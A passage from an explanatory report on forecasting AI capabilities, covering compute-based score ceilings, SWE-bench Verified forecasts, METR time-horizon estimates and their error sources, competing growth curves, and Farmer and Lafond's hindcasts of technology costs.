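Chance also contributes to the coverage errors. In a group of 50 models, a perfectly calibrated ceiling should have one model above it on average, but the number will vary. This variation alone would produce an average coverage error of about 1.5 points. The 2.2-point error is compatible with a ceiling that is nearly right on average, and with one that is badly wrong for a few groups. Zhang and colleagues found the largest errors in a few groups with medium to high compute.

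Coverage stayed within 2 points of the target in every period on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many later models exceeded the ceiling, especially in the earliest comparison. Training methods for mathematics were improving quickly, so the same amount of compute produced better results a few months later.

In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the ceiling by model size. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. Part of the rise came from greater compute, since developers trained later models of the same size on more data. A ceiling that changes little from one quarter to the next can still be far out of date after two years.

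Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer test on Proteus-2k, a set of about 2,400 open models missing from the leaderboard, which they evaluated themselves. The models were released between April 2024 and March 2026, with the last coming out a year after the leaderboard closed. The old ceilings were still above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where models with the most compute scored above the ceiling. This supports the method over a longer period, but the paper presents the comparison mainly in charts and gives no coverage percentages for it.

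### Which models the ceiling covers

The rolling tests compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so none required extrapolating to more compute. A frontier developer's next model will often use more compute than any model on the leaderboard. The forecast for such a model depends on where the curve levels off, which is hard to estimate from scores well below that level.

The models on the leaderboard also differ from those that most forecasters care about. Many entries are modified versions of a few base models. In the first quarter of 2025, 197 entries derived from Llama 3 8B and 185 from Qwen 2.5 14B. All versions of one base model have the same value of *z*, so thousands of entries provide only a few dozen distinct levels of compute. If one base model is unusually good, all its versions can exceed the ceiling together.

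A 2% chance of exceeding the ceiling applies to a model picked at random from this population. A large developer's flagship model has a higher chance, because the developer has probably put much more work into post-training than the typical person who submits a fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues say that a new type of training recipe could also raise the true ceiling, which would show up as more models than expected above the old one. A forecaster would find this out only after those models had been tested.

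Closed models provide a limited check. Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a more flexible one to Epoch AI's results for frontier models with known compute, and the two gave similar score ceilings on the hardest GPQA questions. In other public data on frontier models, scores on MATH Level 5 did not rise with additional compute.

### Six routes to a frontier forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used the leaderboard to choose a method for forecasting the best score at a future date. Each method started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from this input, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The two measures they tried were PC-1, the weighted combination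 of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

Two inputs and three ways to reach the score give six routes. Pimpale and colleagues tested them on 38 leaderboard models that also had Elo ratings. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each route to all the earlier groups. Only models that were at the frontier when they were released counted towards the error. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

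| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast. Straight lines explained at least 91% of the variation in frontier models' Elo and PC-1, whether the input was compute or date. But the route from compute through Elo had the largest forecast error of the six.

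Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date through Elo, which came second, because both are public for nearly all frontier models. If its errors were normally distributed with the same typical size as in the test, a 90% interval would be about ±16 points. That is probably too narrow for a forecast a year ahead, since some of the test periods lasted only two months. The test also included few frontier models, so more data could easily change the ranking of the best routes.

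### The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Scores depend heavily on the program around the model, which gives it tools and sets its number of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

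The researchers therefore forecast scores for January 2026 of about 54% with a simple program and 87% with the best available one (the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%). They gave no intervals for these scores, but they gave a 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027 for the date when the best agents would reach 90%, with a central estimate of March 2026.

The best published score in January 2026 was 80.9%, by Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025) describes it as a record in late December, and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which compiles published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% in early February. The closest comparison for simple programs is a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop. Claude Opus 4.5 led that leaderboard with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February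 Exam Results Are In* (2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 85% to 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple agents, January 2026 | 54% to 55% | 76.8%, on a leaderboard from February |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The forecast for the best agents was 4 to 6 points too high, which is good for a forecast made nearly a year ahead. The forecast for simple agents was about 22 points too low, outside the ±16 points the backtest suggested. Even GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, exceeded that forecast, with a score of 59.9% on the same simple-agent leaderboard, as cited in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

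The forecasts implied a gap of at least 30 points between simple and elaborate programs, but the actual gap was about 4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from models that did not reason at length before answering, and that a shift to models that did could make progress faster than forecast. The 76.8% came from a model set to a high level of reasoning. Such models can plan and check their own work, which earlier models needed an elaborate program to do. The two simple set-ups also differed, so part of the 22 points may come from the test conditions. The forecast could have failed even if the Elo trend was right, because the relation between Elo and the benchmark score had changed.

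Published scores may also overstate ability. Codesota's *SWE-bench* reports that OpenAI stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified because leaked problems and shortcuts had inflated the results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 70% on it but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to reduce this inflation. Other differences between the tests may account for some of the drop.

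The date when models crossed the 90% mark fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, whether or not unreleased models count. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, about a month after the central estimate. Anthropic had not made that model generally available, and the best score listed for a public model that month was 87.6%, by Claude Opus 4.7. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with a simple program, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). But the interval was 23 months wide, and a single success is very weak evidence that the method's intervals are calibrated. The central estimate for simple agents was at least 16 months too late.

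## How wide should the interval be when the forecast rests on release dates?

A forecaster who knows nothing about a future model's size or training can still guess when it will appear. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict benchmark scores. The best-known forecasts based on release dates predict a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes successfully half the time. When METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points fall nearly on a straight line. It is easy to extend the line to a future date, but much harder to put a range on the result.

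### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
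3. Have each AI model attempt every task about eight times, and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, fit a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against release date.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its horizon for 80% success is therefore a quarter of its ordinary horizon. For the real models, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the ordinary one.

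Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues computed intervals with a three-level bootstrap. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled task families (groups of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks.

### One model, the trend and the next model

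The method produces three ranges that are easy to confuse. The table gives an example of each. The first and last examples come from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min (95%) |
| Doubling time, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days (95%) |
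| Horizon of a future OpenAI model, April 2026 | not given | up to 13 h 25 min (97.5th percentile) |

The range for a single measured model's horizon is wide because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. A sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole trend line up but hardly changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. For the same reason, two models' ranges can overlap even when one is clearly better.

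A wide range for one model also makes that model a poor test of the trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the predictions from seven-month and four-month doubling times and was compatible with both.

Over one year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 if it doubles every 166 days and 2.9 if it doubles every 240 days. That range is a confidence interval for the trend, so it leaves out the scatter of individual models around that trend. The linear trend explains about 96% of the variance in log horizon, but because the horizons span nearly 12 doublings, the remaining 4% is a typical scatter of roughly 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6.

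For its April 2026 forecast, METR took a growth rate and a starting horizon from each bootstrap sample, extended the trend, and reported the 97.5th percentile of the results. This method accounts for uncertainty about the current model and the growth rate, but not for how far the next model might fall from the trend. METR says it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

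An unreleased model adds a problem because it has no release date. METR moved its starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. A 60-day lag changes the forecast by 37% at a doubling time of 131 days, which METR later estimated for models since 2023.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI models will reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It reflects noise in the data and some choices of method, but not future changes in the trend or the difference between test tasks and real work. They say most of the uncertainty comes from those last two sources.

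Errors in the trend's slope shift the forecast date for reaching a long time horizon much more than errors in its level. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, a one-month horizon is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 got a range of 5 to 66 hours

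Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, which is about 2.3 times the lower end.

METR had few tasks that were hard enough for Opus 4.6. By then, the suite had grown to 228 tasks, of which 31 took at least eight hours and none took more than 30 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Estimating the length at which success falls to 50% requires tasks that the model usually fails. When a bootstrap sample includes very few of them, the fitted curve reaches 50% at a length far beyond the longest task. The 66-hour upper end is an extrapolation, since it is more than twice as long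 as any task in the suite.

Earlier models had a similar problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 were. Adding long tasks narrowed the intervals. When METR enlarged the suite in early 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate.

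The new suite also provides a rough test of the old intervals. METR lists estimates from both suites for seven models, and the new estimate fell inside the old 95% range for six of them. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1. The test is lenient because the new suite kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, although METR revised some of them.

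Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. A forecast based on this trend therefore applies to a particular set of tasks, and the doubling time can change by a fifth when METR updates them.

### What the published intervals leave out

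The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how individual attempts turn out. In March 2026, METR published a note on the other sources of error. The table summarizes its estimates for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | In the published interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
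| Leaving out tasks that are public | No | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |
| Errors in the tasks' human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| More complex statistical models | No | Unclear |

The shape of the curve matters because failures on easy tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon. On the standard curve, a strong model has an almost 100% chance of success on very short tasks, so the curve fits badly if the model fails a few of them. A shallower curve fits better, but its 50% point falls at longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

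An error in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep curves, which made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their horizons. Removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, because an upward error makes a task more likely to reach the top of the list. These overestimates make the horizons of the best models too long.

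To estimate this bias, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowered it to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep a horizon within its published range, but this combination puts Opus 4.6 at the very bottom of its range. Since most of the omitted errors push the estimate in the same direction, widening the interval equally on both sides would not correct the bias.

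The testing software is another source of error. When METR ran the original tasks on two platforms, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the first and 78 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on the first and 164 on the second. Some of the difference is due to luck in individual attempts, but o3's task scores were significantly higher on the first platform.

### Four curves through the same data

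All the ranges so far depend on the assumption that horizons grow exponentially. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tested that assumption with a Bayesian model of METR's results. The model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time humans take but also varies between tasks of the same length. Moss let ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic curve, a power law, or an S-shaped curve that levels off.

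The four predict results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ, as the following table shows for two horizons. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of automated coding. Ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
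| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Under the straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. That range is valid only if growth is exponential, because the other curves have no constant doubling time. Moss adds that all the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

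A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right has to include the disagreement between curves in the interval. The total variance is the average variance within each curve plus the variance of the curves' central estimates. Suppose the straight line and the quadratic are equally likely. For the one-month horizon, their central dates are 10 months apart, and the combined standard deviation is 6.6 months, compared with 3.6 for the straight line alone. For the 125-year horizon, the dates are 31 months apart, and the combined standard deviation is 18 months, compared with 7. Disagreement between the curves accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance at that longer horizon.

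The S-shaped curve has an even larger effect. If a forecaster gives it just a 5% chance, the probability that the horizon never reaches one month is more than 2.5%, so a central 95% interval for the date has no upper limit.

Thomas Kwa objected that Moss had used only recent models, and that some of the curves would fit the data from 2019 onwards poorly. Moss added the older models and found that the fits still differed little. Kwa and colleagues had rejected a linear trend and a hyperbolic one because they fitted badly. They decided against more flexible curves because 12 frontier models were too few to fit them reliably, and noted that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks exponential. This is a good reason to use the simple curve for a central estimate, but it doesn't justify giving the other curves no probability when setting the interval.

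Even the current time horizon at 80% success is in dispute. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes. Moss's model gives about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also used randomly chosen tasks in a Bayesian model, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspects that Moss's 5-minute figure is too low because the analysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

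### A forecast one year ahead

Together, these parts give a rough interval for a model released one year from now. Counting in doublings is easiest because the variances of independent errors in log horizon add.

| Source of error | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|
| Growth rate, if the 131-day trend (107 to 161) continues | 0.3 |
| Scatter of individual models around the line | 0.7 |
| Choice of tasks, at a factor of 2 either way | 0.5 |
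| Equal chances of a 131-day and a 207-day doubling time | 0.5 |
| All combined | 1.0 |

The 90% interval is a factor of 1.4 either way with the growth rate alone, and about 3.3 either way with all four. In the second case, the upper end is 11 times the lower end, so a central forecast of 24 hours would have a range of about 7 to 80 hours. The calculation assumes that one of two steady trends will continue. If progress behaved like a random walk with drift, errors would accumulate over time and the interval would have to be wider.

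### Does a doubling mean the same at every length?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Their baseline was a version of METR's curve with the same steepness β for every AI model. This version had predicted held-out results better than METR's original in almost all their tests.

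They compared it with two alternatives. Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never fall. They fitted this curve to all the AI models together, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. Model 2 also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which can deviate from the curve, and lets tasks in the same family share part of that deviation.

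Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. All of an AI model's attempts at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent, as the baseline assumes. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results.

Nguyen and Fithian hid about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the hidden results. On average, both alternatives did better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the three methods give nearly the same estimates.

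One of the two diagnostic plots the paper proposes shows each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes a human. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The other plot shows AI models' chance of success against their release dates, with a line for each of several task lengths, measured in human time, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines for two lengths are far apart, task length is a good predictor of success. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, so task length is a poor predictor within that range.

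A flat stretch, where difficulty rises slowly with human time, widens the interval for a horizon. If difficulty rises half as fast with each doubling of human time, the same uncertainty about a model's ability covers twice as many doublings of horizon. The estimates for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 were in or near the flat stretch, which may be why they changed so much when METR changed its tasks.

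The same problem affects forecasts of horizons beyond 30 hours, and there are no data to correct for it. Nguyen and Fithian say that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly with length among longer tasks, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal this. If difficulty rises slowly, horizons will grow rapidly while ability improves at its usual pace.

They do not dispute the exponential growth, since their fits do not use release dates. When they rescaled Model 2's estimates of ability and compared them with METR's published horizons, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore be a better guide to general ability on these tasks than to the length of task a model can complete.

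### How well have the forecasts done?

Horizons have grown faster than the 2019–2025 trend. On the enlarged suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Ten months later, the trend's 207-day doubling time would have given 5.4 hours, and its 95% range of 166 to 240 days would have given 4.7 to 6.9 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of about 115 days.

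Measurement error could explain part of the gap, since the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was above the long-run line and that growth since 2024 might be faster, but they had only seven frontier models from that period. Their interval described average growth over six years, and growth in the following year appears to have been outside it.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that agentic coding had progressed faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. A related forecast, based on data up to April 2026, concerned the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's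 GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure.

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours and the 20th percentile was 15. At the 80th percentile, Cotra expected the horizon to be too long for METR to measure accurately, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. The range from 15 to 40 hours is therefore a 60% interval.

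The longest reported horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. It would grow to about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 207 days, and to about 40 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Cotra's 80th percentile was close to the central forecast of the faster trend. Applying the four sources of error above to a forecast midway between the two trends gives a 60% interval of about 15 to 50 hours, so the width of Cotra's range was reasonable given what forecasters knew in January.

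Weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. That is four times the median of the January forecast and well above its 80th percentile. A year earlier, Cotra had instead overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark in a set of forecasts.

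Part of the new uncertainty was about the measure itself. A team can split one person's year-long project into smaller pieces much more easily than it can split a one-hour task. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably completes tasks of about 80 hours might handle far longer projects. Its horizon in human hours could then grow faster than exponentially without a matching jump in ability.

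METR's measurements may never show which forecast was right. The last entry in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, dated May 8, 2026, adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On the same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a published horizon. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, also describe Claude Mythos as the chart's last point. Almost all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range lies above the 16-hour limit, where the current tasks cannot reliably distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100.

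## Does it matter that AI models are engineered and not evolved?

Every method for making an interval depends on some feature of past progress continuing, such as its average rate, the size of its random variations or the resemblance between related models. AI developers can deliberately change all three. Species have no designer who could do this, so there is reason to distrust interval methods that AI forecasters borrow from biology. But developers also want predictable results, and forecasters have had some success with other engineered products, such as transistors and solar panels.

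### How engineering can break an interval

Developers decide which abilities to improve. If a company wants its next model to excel at programming, the model will probably improve more on programming benchmarks than on others. A forecaster who sets the width of a programming interval from errors on all benchmarks then treats the errors as exchangeable, even though the programming error was likely from the start to be one of the largest.

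Developers also choose which models to release. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model, whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 points, and releases the best one. On average, the released version scores 9.3 points above the expected score for a single version, and the other four score 2.3 points below it. A forecaster who has seen only released models, and assumes that unreleased ones come from the same population, would overestimate an unreleased version's score by about 11.6 points. The bias can also reverse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, although it was more capable than its predecessors.

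In a family tree, two lineages are assumed to move independently after they split. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, sometimes a rival's, breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, two released models are each one unit from an unreleased ancestor, and σ² is 9. If distillation gives their movements since the split a correlation of 0.5, the correct 90% interval for the ancestor widens from ±3.5 to ±4.3. But distillation also makes the two scores more alike, so a forecaster who estimates σ² from the differences between many such pairs would get 4.5 instead of 9 and report ±2.5. That interval would contain the ancestor's score only 66% of the time.

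Merging, which combines the parameters of two models into one, produces a pattern that no tree can represent. Suppose models A and B are unrelated, and the score of a merged model M is the average of theirs. M then shares half of its variation with A and half with B. On a tree, that would require A and B to share at least as much with each other, but they share nothing. A forecaster could instead use a network that allows a model to have two parents, but Wu and colleagues point out that the links between models are often undocumented.

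Developers also use AI models in the research that produces the next ones. If this speeds up progress, the average gain per step rises, but a trend forecast is based on the assumption that it stays constant. Suppose the expected gain grows at each step by a tenth of the standard deviation of a single step's gain, and the forecaster extends the average gain of the past ten steps. The 90% interval then contains the actual result 85% of the time one step ahead, 61% five steps ahead and 28% ten steps ahead. Time horizons lengthened faster after early 2025 than their six-year trend implied, although that alone does not show why.

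### What a jump does to coverage

New training recipes can raise scores suddenly, which breaks the assumption that steps are normally distributed. Suppose the ordinary gain at each step has a known mean and a standard deviation of 1, and each step also has a 10% chance of an extra gain of 5. A forecaster whose record contains no jumps would give a 90% interval of ±1.645 around the expected gain for one step and ±3.29 for four.

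One step ahead, there is a 90% chance of no jump, in which case the interval contains the score 90% of the time, as intended. A jump almost always puts the score outside the interval, so coverage is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Four steps ahead, the chance of no jump is only 66%, which contributes 59 percentage points of coverage. The interval is also wide enough to contain the score in about a fifth of the cases with exactly one jump, which adds 6 points and brings the total to 65%.

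| Steps ahead | Inside the interval | Above it | Below it | Inside, if the record had included jumps at their usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 65% | 32% | 3% | 92% |
| 10 | 53% | 45% | 2% | 91% |

The last column is for a forecaster with a long record that includes jumps. That forecaster would estimate a higher average gain and a standard deviation of 1.8 per step, and an ordinary normal interval would have about the right coverage. The interval would still miss 94% of the one-step cases with a jump, so it is calibrated on average but unreliable when a redesign occurs.

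If each step has a 10% chance of a jump, the probability of seeing none is 59% over five steps and 12% over twenty. Forecasters with only a few comparable models may therefore have no evidence of jumps even when jumps are fairly common.

### Why engineering might make forecasts easier

Zhang and colleagues describe predictable scaling as a goal in recent reports on frontier models. Developers control how much computing power they use and can plan a large run around a forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4. They can also drop a recipe if its pilot runs are erratic, whereas natural selection cannot reject a mutation because of what it would do many generations later. Large models therefore come mostly from recipes that behaved well at small scale, which should reduce the scatter around a forecast.

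Competition can also make the best score across companies rise more smoothly than a single company's scores. If five developers' models scatter independently around the same trend, the best of the five varies by about a third less than any one of them. Companies that fall behind can copy published methods, hire staff from competitors or distil from a better model, which keeps them near the same trend.

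Progress is smoother still if it comes from many small improvements. In the jump example, the extra gains average 0.5 per step and add 2.25 to the variance. Ten independent improvements of 0.5, each with a 10% chance of arriving in a given step, would also average 0.5 per step but add only 0.225 to the variance. Almost every record would include some of them, so the forecaster's estimate of the trend would already include their effect.

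An outsider forecasting one unreleased model doesn't have all of these advantages. Outsiders usually can't see the developer's pilot runs or inputs. A smooth frontier helps predict the best score in the industry, but a particular company's model can fall well below it. When every developer adopts a new method at once, the forecasts for all their models miss in the same direction.

Some problems that undermine intervals for AI models also undermine intervals for species. The laboratory viruses shrank in parallel, the estimate for the ancestor of elephants and aardvarks changed greatly once the model allowed jumps, and bacteria pass genes between lineages. The useful evidence is therefore how well forecasters have predicted other things that people design.

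### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

The largest early test of this kind concerns the falling cost of manufactured goods. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster estimates μ from the past *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The error has two parts:

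- The shocks over the next τ years add up, with a total variance of σ²τ.
- The estimate of μ has a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the error in μ by τ, so its variance becomes σ²τ²/*m*.

The total is

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With five past changes, the forecast variance is 1.2σ² one year ahead, 10σ² five years ahead and 100σ² twenty years ahead. At twenty years, 80% of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same five changes, so the interval has to be based on Student's *t* distribution. This makes the 90% interval five years ahead ±6.7 times the estimated σ, compared with ±5.2σ if σ were known.

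The same formula applies to the single training run in the earlier bridge example, with σ² = 1. Five steps past the second checkpoint, the interval was ±3.7 for a forecaster who knew the average rate of improvement. If the forecaster estimates that rate from the ten steps between the two checkpoints, the interval widens to ±4.5.

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper, including chemicals, computer memory, solar modules, beer and DNA sequencing. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, and the cost of milk by 2%. Farmer and Lafond then made hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if at a past date and checked against what followed. They started from every possible year, using five past cost changes each time, and produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

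To combine such different products, they divided each error by the size the formula predicted for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors follow a single *t* distribution. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. If errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals built on half the true variance would contain only about 76% of outcomes.

### Correcting for correlated errors

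The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but an unusually large fall in cost tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. They suggest that the pattern may arise because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes consecutive changes positively correlated. With a long record and a distant horizon, the carry-over multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

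A value of 0.63 made the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. It multiplies the variance by 1.9, which widens the intervals by 38%. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The corrected method gave about a 5% chance that they would cost more than that in 2030, compared with about 1% without the correction.

The hindcasts also overlap. A forecast from 1980 to 1990 and one from 1981 to 1991 share nine years of shocks, so thousands of errors contain much less evidence than their number suggests. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulation:

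1. Generate artificial costs for every technology from the fitted model, with the same number of years as the real data.
2. Make the same overlapping hindcasts on the artificial data.
3. Measure how far the distribution of rescaled errors is from the predicted *t* distribution.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and compare the results with the distance for the real data.

When the researchers set θ to 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulations were further from the prediction than the real data were, depending on the distance measure, so the real errors were compatible with the model. When they set θ to 0.25, close to the average of direct estimates from each technology, the share was about 1% or less, so they rejected that value.

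This is good evidence for the method, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose 0.63 to fit the same errors they then tested, which guaranteed that the average size of the errors would be about right, but not that the results would agree across horizons or in the shape of the distribution. They also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster in the past could not have known to leave out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The researchers tested the whole distribution of errors but did not report what share of outcomes fell inside 90% intervals.

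Some of the technologies had abrupt changes in trend, and Farmer and Lafond left them in. θ was chosen to match a record that includes the resulting errors, so they widen the intervals, just as jumps in a long history do in the example above. Rare, extreme errors were less of a problem than one might expect from inventions. Forecasts also improved as the history grew from 4 years to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's rate of progress is stable. If new methods regularly made old data useless, a longer history would have helped less.

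### Later tests

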